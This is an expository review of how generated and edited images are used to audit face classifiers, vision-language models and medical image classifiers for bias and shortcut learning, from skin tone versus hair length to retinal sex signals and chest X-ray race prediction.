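This classifier's error rate is almost four times as high for dark-skinned women, although skin tone itself has no effect on the classifier. Groups in collected photographs can also differ in age, pose, lighting and expression, and any of these could cause the higher error rate.

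The unequal error rates harm the same people whatever the cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. Developers should add photographs of dark-skinned women to the training data if the classifier has trouble with dark skin, or photographs of short-haired women of every skin tone if it has trouble with short hair.

### Early audits with generated faces

McDuff, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Bias in Classifiers using Generative Models*, trained a GAN that takes a race and a gender as inputs along with the random code. Their training data had 5,000 celebrity photographs from each of four groups, half of men and half of women. They used the generated faces to test two commercial services, from IBM and SightEngine, that find faces in images and classify their gender:

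| | All faces | Black | South Asian | Northeast Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, faces missed | 8.05% | 16.9% | 7.63% | 3.96% |
| IBM, wrong gender | 8.26% | 9.00% | 2.13% | 20.0% |
| SightEngine, faces missed | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.53% |
| SightEngine, wrong gender | 2.84% | 3.39% | 0.74% | 5.85% |

McDuff and colleagues write that both services failed at significantly higher rates on African and South Asian faces. Their figures don't support the claim about South Asian faces, because both services got the gender of those faces wrong less often than average.

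To find failures quickly, the team used a search that picks each new face in light of the earlier results. The search maximises:

(1 − α)L_c + α · (distance to the nearest failure already found)

L_c is 1 if the service gets the face wrong and 0 otherwise. The distance term stops the search from returning to the same kind of face. In tests on the IBM service, the search found almost 50% more failures than random sampling. However, an error rate calculated from these faces would be too high, because the search favours faces that the service gets wrong.

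A more basic limitation is that the groups contain different faces rather than edited versions of the same faces. If the training photographs of Northeast Asian men often show fringes or make-up, the generated faces will too. McDuff and colleagues suggest these features as possible reasons for the gender errors. Generating the faces with a GAN made the groups equal in size but did not remove this confounding.

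Denton, Hutchinson and colleagues (2019), in *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias*, compared each face with an edited version of itself. They studied a classifier that detects smiles in celebrity photographs. For each attribute, such as heavy make-up, they collected latent codes for photographs with and without it and trained a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction d at right angles to the boundary then adds the attribute to any code z. With G for the generator and f for the smile classifier's score, the *score sensitivity* is the average of:

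f(G(z + d)) − f(G(z))

They also counted flips to "smiling" and flips to "not smiling" separately, since the two would cancel out in an average.

Edits to make-up, age, hair colour and stubble flipped the smile prediction for some faces whose mouths looked unchanged. In real photographs, the classifier wrongly detected a smile in 19% of unsmiling faces with heavy make-up, but in only 12% of those without it. Make-up may be the reason, but the make-up direction also changed the hair and sometimes added or removed a beard.

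In *Gender Slopes*, Joo and Kärkkäinen (2020) audited image-labelling services from Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai, which return labels such as "nurse" for a photograph. They collected photographs of people in 129 occupations and edited each face into seven versions, from very feminine to very masculine. Their editor has an encoder that learns to leave gender out of its code and a decoder that takes gender as a separate number, *a*. They pasted only the facial skin back into the photograph, so the hair, clothes and background stayed the same.

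For each label, they calculated the share of photographs that received it at each value of *a*, divided this by the share at *a* = 0, and fitted a straight line. Google's slope for "nurse" was −0.073. If 200 neutral faces received the label, about 185 would receive it after a step of 1 towards masculine, and about 215 after a step of 1 towards feminine. Some of the other slopes were larger:

| Label | Service | Gender slope |
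|---|---|---|
| Secretary | Clarifai | −0.273 |
| Fashion model | Google | −0.262 |
| Nurse | Amazon | −0.031 |
| Engineer | Google | 0.038 |
| Attorney | Amazon | 0.113 |
| Scientist | IBM | 0.254 |
| Film director | Clarifai | 0.342 |

Most of the results follow stereotypes, though IBM's service gave the label "workman" slightly more often to feminine faces. Joo and Kärkkäinen suspect that the services learned these associations from images on the web. In their image searches, 86% of the faces for "nurse" were women's.

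Fewer labels responded to edits of race than to edits of gender (36 compared with 68), but the largest slope, −0.69, was for race. IBM's service was more likely to return "woman orator", "President of the U.S." and "first lady" when a face looked Black. Photographs of the Obamas in the training data could explain this, in which case the slopes for these labels reflect a resemblance to a few famous people.

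*Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) tested an attractiveness classifier on edited faces. Pale skin raised the score more than any other attribute tested. Li, Wang and colleagues later found the same bias toward lighter skin using their restricted edits.

### Building matched faces

Balakrishnan and colleagues wanted faces that differ in chosen attributes and are alike in everything else. They used StyleGAN2 and edited what they call its "style space", which appears to be *w* and not the per-channel StyleSpace. Their procedure has six steps:

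1. Generate 5,000 random faces and pay people to rate each one for perceived gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, make-up, smiling and how fake it looks. Five people rate each attribute.
2. For each attribute, fit a linear model that predicts the rating from the latent code. The model's weights form a direction, n, along which the predicted rating rises fastest.
3. Adjust the directions so that moving along one does not change the predicted ratings for the others.
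4. Take a random code and move it to the point where all the attributes under study are neutral.
5. From there, step along the adjusted directions to produce a grid of faces, which the researchers call a *transect*.
6. Pay people to rate every face in the grid.

A transect for one attribute is a row of faces, for example from light to dark skin. A transect for two attributes, such as skin tone and hair length, is a square grid of faces that shows every skin tone with every hair length.

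Step 3, called *orthogonalisation*, replaces each direction n_j with a direction v_j that is at right angles to every other n_k. Raising the predicted rating for attribute j by c then takes a step of:

c · v_j / (v_j · n_j)

Suppose the latent space has two dimensions, the direction for hair length is (0.8, 0.6), and the direction for femininity is (0, 1). A step of 1 along the hair direction raises the hair rating by 1 but also raises the femininity rating by 0.6. Removing the femininity component from the hair direction and rescaling the result to length 1 gives (1, 0). A step of 1.25 along this new direction raises the hair rating by 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 and leaves the femininity rating unchanged.

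Without the adjustment, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. Li and Xu, whose search found that a gender classifier relied on head pose, use a penalty to discourage this kind of overlap. Orthogonalisation removes the overlap exactly, but only for attributes that people have rated, and only to the extent that the linear models are accurate.

The ratings in step 6 serve as the correct answers, since a generated face has no gender or age of its own. In one transect, the generator was set to produce a woman but the raters saw a man, so the face counted as a man. Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided using another classifier to produce the ratings, because any bias in it would affect the directions. People supplied about 520,000 ratings in roughly ten hours, which cost about $6,200 at 1.2 cents each.

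### Skin tone or hair length?

For the main experiment, the team made 1,000 transects, each covering every combination of two skin tones, two hair lengths and two genders, for a total of 8,000 faces. They removed faces that looked fake or fell between categories, such as those with medium-length hair, and then removed children and teenagers to match the parliament portraits, which left 5,335 faces. Many transects must have lost some of their eight faces, so the groups being compared are well matched but don't always contain versions of the same faces.

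They tested two gender classifiers of their own, one trained on celebrity photographs (CelebA) and one on FairFace, a collection designed to be more balanced. They chose not to test commercial systems because a company can change its system without notice. On a copy of the parliament portraits, both classifiers did much worse on dark-skinned women, as the commercial systems had. The matched faces gave a different picture:

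| | Parliament portraits | Matched faces |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | More errors on women | More errors on women |
| Skin tone | Many more errors on dark-skinned women | No consistent effect |
| Hair length | Too few long-haired men and short-haired, light-skinned women to tell | More errors on short-haired women, little effect for men |

Among long-haired women, for example, the error rates for light and dark skin did not differ significantly.

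Some differences between the groups remained, so the researchers also used logistic regression to predict each classifier's errors from all the rated attributes together. Each coefficient is a change in the log odds of an error, so a coefficient of 1 would raise a 5% error rate to about 12.5%. Facial hair, gender, make-up, hair length and age had significant effects, while the effect of skin tone was negligible. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the training data should include more long-haired men and short-haired women of all races, and more children. The parliament portraits would instead have led them to recommend adding dark-skinned women.

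The result for short-haired women is convincing because it appears in groups matched on gender and skin tone. The absence of a skin-tone effect is less certain. After collecting the ratings, the team noticed that editing a dark-skinned man's face to look female tended to add earrings. A classifier could use the earrings to recognise dark-skinned women more easily, which would hide any difficulty it had with dark skin. The regression could not correct for this because nobody had rated earrings.

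Real Black and White women may differ in facial features and hair texture as well as skin tone. Orthogonalisation deliberately holds the other rated attributes constant when skin tone changes in a generated face. The gap in the parliament portraits could therefore come partly from features that the transects did not vary. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe hair length as the likely explanation, but the portraits include too few of the relevant women to test this directly.

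### Face recognition without real identities

A face recognition system compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. It can make a *false match*, by accepting two different people as one, or a *false non-match*, by rejecting two photographs of the same person. Testing it usually requires many real people, with several photographs of each. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan used generated faces instead in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023).

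They started with 1,000 random faces and narrowed them down to 100 that were realistic and varied. They redrew each face as a man and a woman in three groups (Black, East Asian and White), which gave 600 *prototypes*. They then changed each prototype's pose, lighting, age and expression one at a time, making four new images per attribute. Including the original, there are 17 images per prototype and 10,200 in total. The generator, EG3D, models the head in three dimensions, so it can turn a face by an exact angle.

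From these images they made 12,000 pairs meant to show the same person and 36,000 meant to show different people of the same race and gender. The generator's settings can't guarantee that the pairs turn out as intended, because ageing a face may make it look like someone else, and two prototypes may happen to look like the same person.

Nine people rated every pair of faces on a five-point scale from "likely same" (0) to "likely different" (1). Liang and colleagues drop the two highest and two lowest ratings and average the other five to get the *Human Consensus Identity Confidence*. Despite the name, a higher value means the faces are more likely to belong to different people. A pair counts as the same person if the average is 0.3 or less.

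Suppose the nine ratings are 0, 0, 0, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The middle five average 0.25, so the pair counts as the same person even though two raters leaned towards different people. Cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.4 gave much the same results. The study collected 432,000 ratings of pairs and another 123,000 of single faces to check that the edits had worked, 555,000 in total.

The team tested three publicly available models, which they had not trained themselves. They report the gaps as curves that trade false matches against false non-matches, not as single figures:

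| What varied | Differences between groups |
|---|---|
| Pose | Racial gaps in all three models; the one trained on Glint360k did much worse on Black women |
| Lighting | Fairly even, though the model trained on MS1MV3 did worse on Black and East Asian women |
| Expression | All three did best on White men |
| Age | All three did worst on Black men |

All the models made the fewest errors on White faces overall, while differences between men and women were less consistent. A mark on each curve shows the results at one fixed threshold. The marks are at different points for different groups, so a company that applies a single threshold to everyone would give some groups more false matches than others.

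Part of the racial gap could come from the generator. If it produces Black faces with less variety than White ones, two Black prototypes will look more alike, and a model will confuse them more often. But human raters found pairs about equally similar or different in every group, which suggests that any lack of variety was not obvious to people.

Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025), in *GANDiff-FR*, combined two kinds of generator. StyleGAN3 draws each base face, and a diffusion model changes its pose, lighting or expression. Their 10,000 images cover five groups, with 200 identities in each. They compared three recognition methods by the share of same-person pairs accepted when the system accepts only 0.01% of different-person pairs:

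| | White | Black | East Asian | South Asian | Hispanic | Largest gap | Gap as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 98.2% | 95.1% | 96.7% | 93.8% | 94.5% | 4.4 points | 6.3 points |
| CosFace | 97.8% | 96.2% | 97.1% | 95.3% | 96.0% | 2.5 points | 3.8 points |
| AdaFace | 98.5% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.2% | 97.5% | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

The last two columns should match, because Reaj and colleagues define the gap as the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's. They don't explain the discrepancy. AdaFace has the smallest gap either way.

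They attribute 42% of the remaining bias to lighting, 31% to pose and 27% to expression. These shares add up to 100%, which leaves nothing for other causes, such as flaws in the generated faces. The shares also fit poorly with the results of Liang and colleagues, who found that performance was fairly even across groups when the lighting changed.

The checks on the images are weaker too. The generator uses an existing face recognition network to keep a person's identity constant, so any bias in that network could carry over into the test. Reaj and colleagues also support their claim of realism with a detector that tells real faces from generated ones with 98.2% accuracy. Such a detector can filter out bad images, but if it is that accurate, the generated faces must still differ systematically from real ones.

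In *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025) audited synthetic face detectors using generated faces with evenly distributed attributes. They found that the detectors were generally biased towards the presence or absence of particular facial attributes.

### Models that judge people by their faces

Vision-language models can answer much broader questions about a face, such as how friendly or well paid someone looks. In *Social perception of faces in a vision-language model*, Hausladen, Knott and colleagues (2024) reused the faces from Liang and colleagues to study CLIP. They measured how well each face matched a phrase such as "a photo of a friendly person", then subtracted how well it matched the same phrase without the adjective.

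Smiling changed these scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. An audit that ignores smiles could therefore mistake a difference in expression for a difference between age groups. CLIP's scores for Black women were often extreme. Their faces matched words for competence less well than any other group's when frowning, but better than any other group's when smiling broadly.

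These patterns were much less clear in two collections of ordinary photographs. Uncontrolled differences between photographs can therefore hide a bias as well as create the appearance of one.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, used one of Google's image models to edit 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. They made ten versions of each, covering five races and two genders, trying to keep the clothes, pose and background the same. They then questioned five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

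When a model had to choose between two versions, it usually chose the man as the higher earner and the woman as the person a user would feel more comfortable approaching. In another test, the models recommended a salary based on a short biography and a portrait. Changing only the face could change the salary, and the racial gaps were largest for chief executives. The direction and size of the gaps varied between models and occupations.

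Chen and colleagues also compared their results with VisBias, a benchmark of ordinary photographs. For each group, they measured how far Gemini's answers differed from its answers for everyone:

| | Ordinary photographs | Edited photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Salary, Black people | 19.4 | 3.9 |
| Salary, Middle Eastern people | 25.8 | 2.1 |
| Education, Black people | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| Education, Asian people | 7.5 | 2.1 |

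Most of the gaps shrank with the edited photographs, as expected if clothing and background had inflated them, but the education gap for Black people grew. The two sets of photographs also show different people and scenes, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the editing.

*StylisticBias* (2026) tests many more attributes, including clothing. It starts with 500 generated faces and makes about 50 versions of each, every one with a single change. The researchers checked 90% of the resulting 25,000 images by eye.

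### Edits that change too much

Entanglement affects these audits too. In the transects of Balakrishnan and colleagues, lengthening a man's hair sometimes gave him a beard. A beard makes a man easier to classify, which may be why long hair appeared to cause so few errors for men. Newer editing methods have similar problems. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can alter a person's apparent age or expression, and they present their results as specific to that method.

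Researchers can limit the problem by editing a narrower attribute. *From Deception to Perception* (2025), a paper on bias in judgements of pain, changes skin tone but not race, because redrawing someone as another race could alter the facial features that show pain. The result is easier to interpret, but this test can't reveal bias against other features that people associate with race.

Some editors may also alter faces differently across demographic groups. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) tests for this with 84 faces, one for each combination of seven races, two genders and six age ranges. It measures how much each editor lightens the skin, alters the person's identity or replaces their features with stereotypical ones. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (2026) compares unrequested changes across gender and skin tone. If an editor lightens dark-skinned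 faces whenever it adds a smile, an audit of a classifier's response to smiling would mix the effects of the smile and the lighter skin, but only for those faces.

### Race and gender as scales

Denton and colleagues chose not to edit gender, although their data had a "male" label. They argue that a direction learned from this label would capture only the features that celebrities of each gender tend to have, and that presenting it as gender would reinforce the idea that men and women should look a certain way. They recommend editing observable features such as beards or hair length. They also cite critics who reject the premise that someone's race could change while everything else stayed the same, because race is a social category and not a separate physical trait.

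Balakrishnan and colleagues reply in part by defining their terms narrowly. By "gender" they mean what a casual observer would report on seeing the picture, not anyone's identity. This is reasonable for auditing a classifier that learned from such reports, but it does not settle which features an edit should include. They note that whether earrings are part of how gender appears depends on the culture. Adding earrings is an error if they are not part of that appearance.

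*Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) had to state explicitly which features could change with gender. Its researchers used an image editor to turn women into men and men into women, then asked people to reject any result in which something else had changed. The guidelines list nine features that may change, including facial hair, jawline, lip fullness and hairline. With a different list, people would have kept different images, and the measured bias might have been different.

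### What human ratings can correct

Generators reproduce the gaps in their training data. StyleGAN2 tends to generate White-looking faces because its training photographs mostly show White people. Balakrishnan and colleagues used human ratings to steer it towards faces of other groups, but they could not determine which kinds of face it was unable to generate.

Removing unrealistic images can make this worse. Liang and colleagues excluded faces that raters considered fake, and found that men with hairstyles more typical of women were common among them. This may matter little in a face recognition test, but in an audit of a gender classifier, the same rule would remove the long-haired men whom the earlier study found missing from ordinary photographs.

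Human ratings also help when a classifier has labelled the faces. Liang and colleagues used a public classifier to label 100,000 generated faces by race and gender before fitting their directions. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) gives the reported accuracy of FairFace, a widely used classifier, as 97% for gender, 90% for race and 73% for age. Errors of this size could skew a direction if they affect some groups more than others. People who rate the finished faces can catch the skew if they are asked about the right attribute.

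The raters may be biased too. People usually recognise faces from their own group more accurately, and Liang and colleagues could not ensure that their raters came from different parts of the world, though Hausladen and colleagues, who reused the faces, describe the raters as diverse. If raters confuse two Black faces more often than two White ones, the audit will count some of the model's correct answers as errors.

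Raters can also make the same mistake as the classifier. If both label a short-haired woman as a man, the audit counts the classifier's answer as correct. Because the face is generated, researchers can't check the label by asking the person shown, as they could with a photograph of a real person.

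## Eye photographs and chest X-rays

Lang and colleagues ran StylEx on eight medical classifiers without first choosing an attribute to test, whereas audits of face classifiers usually start from one that someone already suspects, such as skin tone. A panel of experts interpreted 15 of the attributes that StylEx found. Seven were signs that doctors already knew. The other eight were surprising, and the panel suspected that most of them came from how the dataset was put together.

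### The classifiers and their patients

| Images | Prediction | Positive cases in training | AUC | Attributes reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the eye | Cataract | 2,798 of 62,213 | 0.873 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | HbA1c of 9% or more | 5,273 of 19,324 | 0.702 | 2 |
| Front of the eye | Haemoglobin below 11 g/dL | 2,001 of 26,289 | 0.791 | 2 |
| Retina | Male sex | 25,032 of 54,771 | 0.939 | 1 |
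| Retina | Smoking | 4,769 of 55,976 | 0.708 | 1 |
| Retina | Systolic blood pressure of 140 or more | 23,162 of 55,935 | 0.778 | 1 |
| Chest X-ray | Any abnormality | 79,444 of 245,065 | 0.969 | 3 |
| Chest X-ray | Black race | 7,972 of 42,849 | 0.961 | 3 |

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, and a value of 9% or more means a patient's diabetes is poorly controlled.

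Four of the eight AUCs were below the team's rough threshold of 0.8. The haemoglobin classifier narrowly missed it, with a confidence interval (0.776 to 0.807) that includes 0.8. The classifiers for HbA1c, smoking and blood pressure were clearly below it. A classifier with an AUC of 0.70 does better than chance, but much of what it responds to may have little to do with the condition. Six of the 15 reviewed attributes came from the four classifiers below the threshold.

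Who the patients were matters for interpreting the AUCs. The photographs of the front of the eye came from a Los Angeles County programme that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. Most of these patients were uninsured or had low incomes, and about three quarters of those with a recorded ethnicity were Hispanic. The retinal photographs came from UK Biobank, whose volunteers were aged 40 to 69 and 92% White. To study abnormality in chest X-rays, the team combined images from five Indian hospital centres with a public American collection that contains extra abnormal cases. To study race, they used X-rays from the critical care units of a Boston hospital, where patients had reported their own race on admission.

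### Signs that doctors already knew

Lang and colleagues treated the familiar signs as positive controls. If StylEx could not detect that a cataract classifier relies on cloudiness, readers should not trust its more surprising results.

| Edit | Prediction that it raises | Why doctors would expect this |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy spokes grow from the edge of the lens towards the centre | Cataract | They are one form of cataract |
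| Dimmer red reflex (the glow of the retina through the pupil) | Cataract | A cloudy lens blocks the light |
| Less prominent vessels on the white of the eye | Low haemoglobin | Anaemia makes this tissue pale |
| Narrower retinal arteries | High blood pressure | Arteries constrict early in the disease |
| Wider retinal veins | Smoking | Earlier studies had measured this |
| Larger left ventricle of the heart | Abnormal X-ray | Heart failure and high blood pressure can enlarge it |
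| Wider central chest, or a more prominent bulge of the aorta | Abnormal X-ray | The aorta often enlarges in older people with diseased arteries |

Doctors use some of these signs, such as the spokes of a cataract, to identify the condition. The cataract labels came from ophthalmologists' notes on the photographs, so the classifier may simply have learned what the ophthalmologists looked for. The narrowed arteries are a more demanding test because the blood pressure labels came from a measurement that didn't involve the retina. The classifier still responded to the narrowing, a sign that eye doctors recognise.

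The panel also considered whether the heartbeat or poor positioning could explain the two heart and chest findings. A heart changes size as it beats, but one edit enlarged only part of the heart. Poor positioning can make the central chest look wider, but it should make the heart look wider too, and the edit that widened the central chest left the heart the same size.

These controls show that StylEx can find known signs, but not how many it misses. They also don't show what proportion of its attributes are medically sensible, because an expert chose the 15 partly for being physiologically plausible. For low haemoglobin, five coordinates passed the automatic search, but the panel reviewed only two, those for the vessels and the eyeliner. The other three could show more signs of anaemia or more shortcuts.

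StylEx had already passed a similar test in 2021. *Explaining in Style* applied it to a classifier for diabetic macular oedema, and the edits showed hard exudates, the deposits typical of that condition.

Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) criticize that result in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*. They say the researchers released too little code and information about the model for others to reproduce it, as the replication teams also found. They also object that the edited retinas begin to show signs of the target class before the classifier's decision changes.

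The second criticism is weaker. A classifier's score normally rises gradually, and the decision changes only when the score crosses a threshold. Suppose a healthy retina starts with a logit of −3 for disease, and the full edit adds 6. After 40% of the edit, the logit is −0.6 and the probability has risen from 5% to 35%. The deposits are visible and already affect the score, but the classifier still classifies the image as healthy. The deposits' early appearance would be a problem only if the score barely changed as they grew.

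Ilanchezian and colleagues generate retinal counterfactuals with a diffusion model. The model starts from a partly noisy version of a photograph and removes the noise in steps, while a classifier's gradients push the image towards the requested class and a penalty keeps it close to the original. In their tests, experts could not tell the edited retinal photographs from real ones, but they did better than chance at spotting edited OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section.

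The results look realistic, but they are less useful for showing what a single classifier relies on. All the lesions appear together, so nobody can tell how much each contributes. The gradients also come partly from a second classifier, which Ilanchezian and colleagues trained to resist adversarial examples because such a classifier produces clearer features. A lesion in the image could therefore reflect what the second classifier has learned, even if the first gives that lesion little weight.

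### Sex in the retina

Doctors cannot normally tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, but the classifier that Lang and colleagues studied predicted it with an AUC of 0.94. The attribute the panel reviewed was the visibility of the choroid, a layer of blood vessels behind the retina. Making these vessels easier to see raised the classifier's predicted probability that the patient was male.

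Earlier research had suggested the opposite. The panel proposed that men and women in UK Biobank might differ in short-sightedness, eye length or retinal pigment, any of which can affect how clearly the choroid shows through.

Lang and colleagues present the finding less cautiously in the discussion. They describe the same kind of change as more pigment raising the probability of female sex, and say that this adds to existing evidence of sex differences in the choroid's thickness. The direction is consistent between the two descriptions, since pigment hides the vessels. But in the other section, they present the result as contradicting earlier work rather than supporting it.

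*Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026), a later study, offers some support for the panel's explanation. It used a simpler model whose inputs people can understand. The researchers took 42 measurements from each of 1,653 healthy right eyes on the Japanese island of Kumejima. These covered the angles of the main vessels, the shape of the optic disc, the position of the fovea (the centre of sharp vision) and the colour at nine places. A form of logistic regression combined them into a score from 0 (most masculine) to 1 (most feminine).

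This model identified sex correctly 80.4% of the time. Women had more oval optic discs, vessels closer to the fovea, and greener tissue around the disc. One of the colour measurements is the tessellation index:

R / (R + G + B)

R, G and B are the average red, green and blue brightness. The index rises when the red choroid shows through. A patch with values of 120, 60 and 20 has an index of 0.60, which falls to 0.55 if the green value is 80. Greener tissue in women fits the edit that Lang and colleagues found, in which a less visible choroid shifted the classifier towards "female". Yamashita and colleagues had found in an earlier analysis of the same islanders that longer eyes tended to have more masculine retinas, in both sexes. The panel had named eye length as a possible cause.

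This is indirect evidence. The islanders were Japanese and the UK Biobank volunteers were mostly White, and the two groups may differ in both eye length and pigment. A model built on 42 measurements also leaves out some of the information a neural network can use, as Yamashita and colleagues acknowledge.

Their results for smoking are a good illustration of how a confounder works. Smokers had more masculine retinas than non-smokers, with average scores of 0.39 and 0.57. Within each sex, however, the difference almost vanished:

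| | Smokers | Non-smokers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.39 | 0.57 |
| Men | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Women | 0.65 | 0.64 |

The reason is that 69.5% of the men smoked and only 15.1% of the women did, so 83% of the smokers were men, compared with 27% of the non-smokers. A retinal classifier trained on these people could predict smoking just by recognising men. When a classifier gives only two possible scores, its AUC is:

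AUC = ½ (1 + share of positive cases with the higher score − share of negative cases with the higher score)

A classifier that recognised sex perfectly and nothing else would have an AUC of ½ (1 + 0.83 − 0.27) = 0.78 for smoking, higher than the 0.71 of the smoking classifier that Lang and colleagues explained. An AUC of 0.71 therefore does not prove that a classifier has found the effects of smoke on blood vessels. The comparison does not show that their classifier relied on sex, because smoking habits in Britain may differ much less between men and women. The panel had a similar worry about heart disease, which widens the retinal veins and is so common among smokers that separating the two would be difficult.

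Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, reduced such confounding before training. They selected 2,967 photographs of eyes with diabetic damage so that the men and women were similar in age, ethnicity, HbA1c and severity of disease. Two classifiers still predicted sex, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.75.

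Delavari and colleagues' heatmaps highlighted the macula, the central part of the retina, in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. *Learning from small data*, an earlier study with few examples, also found that heatmaps highlighted the optic disc in men, but those in women were more diffuse and followed the vessels. It also found plausible heatmaps for the correct sex on photographs the model had misclassified. Delavari and colleagues suggest that women with diabetes may be more prone to macular oedema, but they accept that a heatmap cannot show which lesion or other feature the classifier used. The choroid lies behind the macula and the outer vessels but not behind the optic disc, so the heatmaps neither confirm nor rule out that the classifiers used it.

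### Eyelids, eyeliner and a ring around the iris

The panel reviewed two attributes for HbA1c. The first was the colour of the eyelid margin, and making it paler raised the predicted probability of poorly controlled diabetes. The eyelid margin contains the meibomian glands, which produce the oily layer of the tears. Disease of these glands is more common in people with diabetes, so the panel suggested that the pallor might be a subtle sign of gland disease.

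Lang and colleagues later presented this as an example of a possible new signal. But a link between gland disease and diabetes is an incomplete explanation, because everyone in the dataset had diabetes. The gland disease would have to be worse in patients with high HbA1c, whose diabetes is poorly controlled, and Lang and colleagues do say that it may be more severe in people with raised blood sugar. The panel also listed medicines, irritants, hygiene and make-up as possible causes of a pale lid. The attribute came from the least accurate of the eight classifiers, and Lang and colleagues warn against using it alone for screening.

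The panel suspected that the haemoglobin classifier responded to eyeliner because of confounding by sex and age, and advised researchers to deal with this confounding before anyone used the model.

This account relies partly on low haemoglobin being common in women of reproductive age, which fits the dataset poorly. The median patient in the eye photographs was 57.8 years old, and the middle half of the patients spanned only 12.5 years, so most of the women were probably past that age. A simpler explanation is that women tend to have lower haemoglobin than men and the study used the same cut-off of 11 for both. Age could even work against the association, because haemoglobin also tends to be lower in elderly people. If older women wear less eyeliner, eyeliner would be a sign of higher haemoglobin among women. The panel suggested repeating the analysis separately for each sex, which would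 help to settle this.

The second HbA1c attribute was the corneal arcus, the pale ring whose effect had surprised the panel's clinicians. Thickening the ring raised the predicted probability that the patient was over 60, as expected, but lowered the predicted probability of high HbA1c, even though HbA1c tends to rise with age.

Team members who knew the dataset suggested survivorship bias. The screening programme refers patients with serious eye disease to other doctors, and those patients often have high HbA1c. Older patients who are still in the programme therefore tend to be the healthier ones. This invented example shows how referrals could reverse the relation between age and HbA1c:

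| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| High HbA1c on joining | 300 of 1,000 (30%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) |
| Patients with high HbA1c who are referred elsewhere | 30 | 240 |
| High HbA1c among those who stay | 270 of 970 (28%) | 160 of 760 (21%) |

A classifier trained on the patients who stay would learn that signs of age predict good blood sugar control. It would then be wrong about older people in general, who are more likely to have high HbA1c in this example.

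Lang and colleagues plotted HbA1c and the rate of diabetic eye disease against age in the dataset, and reported that the plots supported this explanation. The plots can show that older patients in the programme have better control, but not that referrals are the cause. For instance, people with poor control may die younger, or people who develop diabetes early may have a form that is harder to control. Under any of these explanations, arcus would be associated with good control because it is a sign of age. The panel considered eye movements and camera exposure unlikely explanations.

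### Darker X-rays

One of the three attributes for the abnormality classifier was the darkness of the X-ray. The panel's explanation was based on how X-rays are taken. In the standard *posteroanterior* (PA) view, the patient stands in a radiology room and the rays pass from back to front. In an *anteroposterior* (AP) view, they pass from front to back, usually from a portable machine at the bedside of a patient too ill to stand. Portable X-rays vary more in exposure. If they are more often dark, a classifier could learn to associate darkness with illness without using any information from the lungs.

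The version that Lang and colleagues published in *eBioMedicine* in 2024 still contains the paper's contradiction over whether underexposure or overexposure raises the abnormality score. They probably meant overexposure, because more radiation makes an X-ray darker.

The link to bedside X-rays is also a guess. Lang and colleagues give no counts of AP and PA views for the abnormality dataset, and this classifier had no outputs for sex or age that could have revealed a confounder. The panel suggested other explanations, including differences between hospitals, technicians, and digital and film X-rays. The mixture of sources is another possibility, because the American collection contained extra abnormal cases. If its X-rays were also darker than the Indian ones, darkness would indicate which collection an image came from.

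Lang and colleagues suggest training separate classifiers for AP and PA images. That should remove the shortcut if the view causes it, but a classifier trained only on AP images could still use darkness to identify the hospital.

### Race and the height of the collarbones

Radiologists are not trained to identify race from a chest X-ray and generally cannot do it, so the AUC of 0.96 needs an explanation. The panel reviewed three attributes:

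| Edit | Effect on the predicted probability of Black race | Panel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Ribs, shoulder blades and other bones stand out more | Raises it | New association that needs investigation |
| Larger upper lungs | Lowers it | Probably a confounder |
| Higher collarbones relative to the top of the lungs | Lowers it | Probably a confounder |

Denser bones stand out more on an X-ray, though the panel did not treat any difference in density as biological. A change in exposure or contrast can also make bones stand out more when their density is the same, and the edit alone is not enough to tell these two causes apart.

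Large upper lungs are a typical sign of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Some studies suggest that this disease is less common among Black people, but others have found that doctors screen Black patients for it less often, so the recorded rates may be wrong. The panel knew of no racial difference in lung volume itself.

The collarbones are the most instructive case because Lang and colleagues could compare the explanation with counts from the dataset. Collarbones appear higher in AP images. Black people in the United States are hospitalised at higher rates, so the panel expected more of their X-rays to be bedside AP images. On that reasoning, higher collarbones should have raised the predicted probability of Black race, but they lowered it.

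The panel also considered curvature of the upper spine, which often accompanies low bone density and makes the collarbones appear lower. Low bone density is less strongly associated with Black than White race, so this explanation also predicts that higher collarbones would raise the probability. Both explanations were plausible given general medical knowledge, but they predicted the wrong direction of effect.

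The counts resolved part of the puzzle. In this dataset, AP images made up 68.9% of the X-rays of Black patients and 75.9% of those of White patients. The last two rows of this table divide the image counts by the number of patients in each group:

| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP images | 3,757 | 16,015 | 5,136 | 79,752 |
| PA images | 1,450 | 7,232 | 2,625 | 25,292 |
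| Patients | 1,914 | 8,840 | 3,315 | 33,552 |
| AP images per patient | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.55 | 2.38 |
| PA images per patient | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

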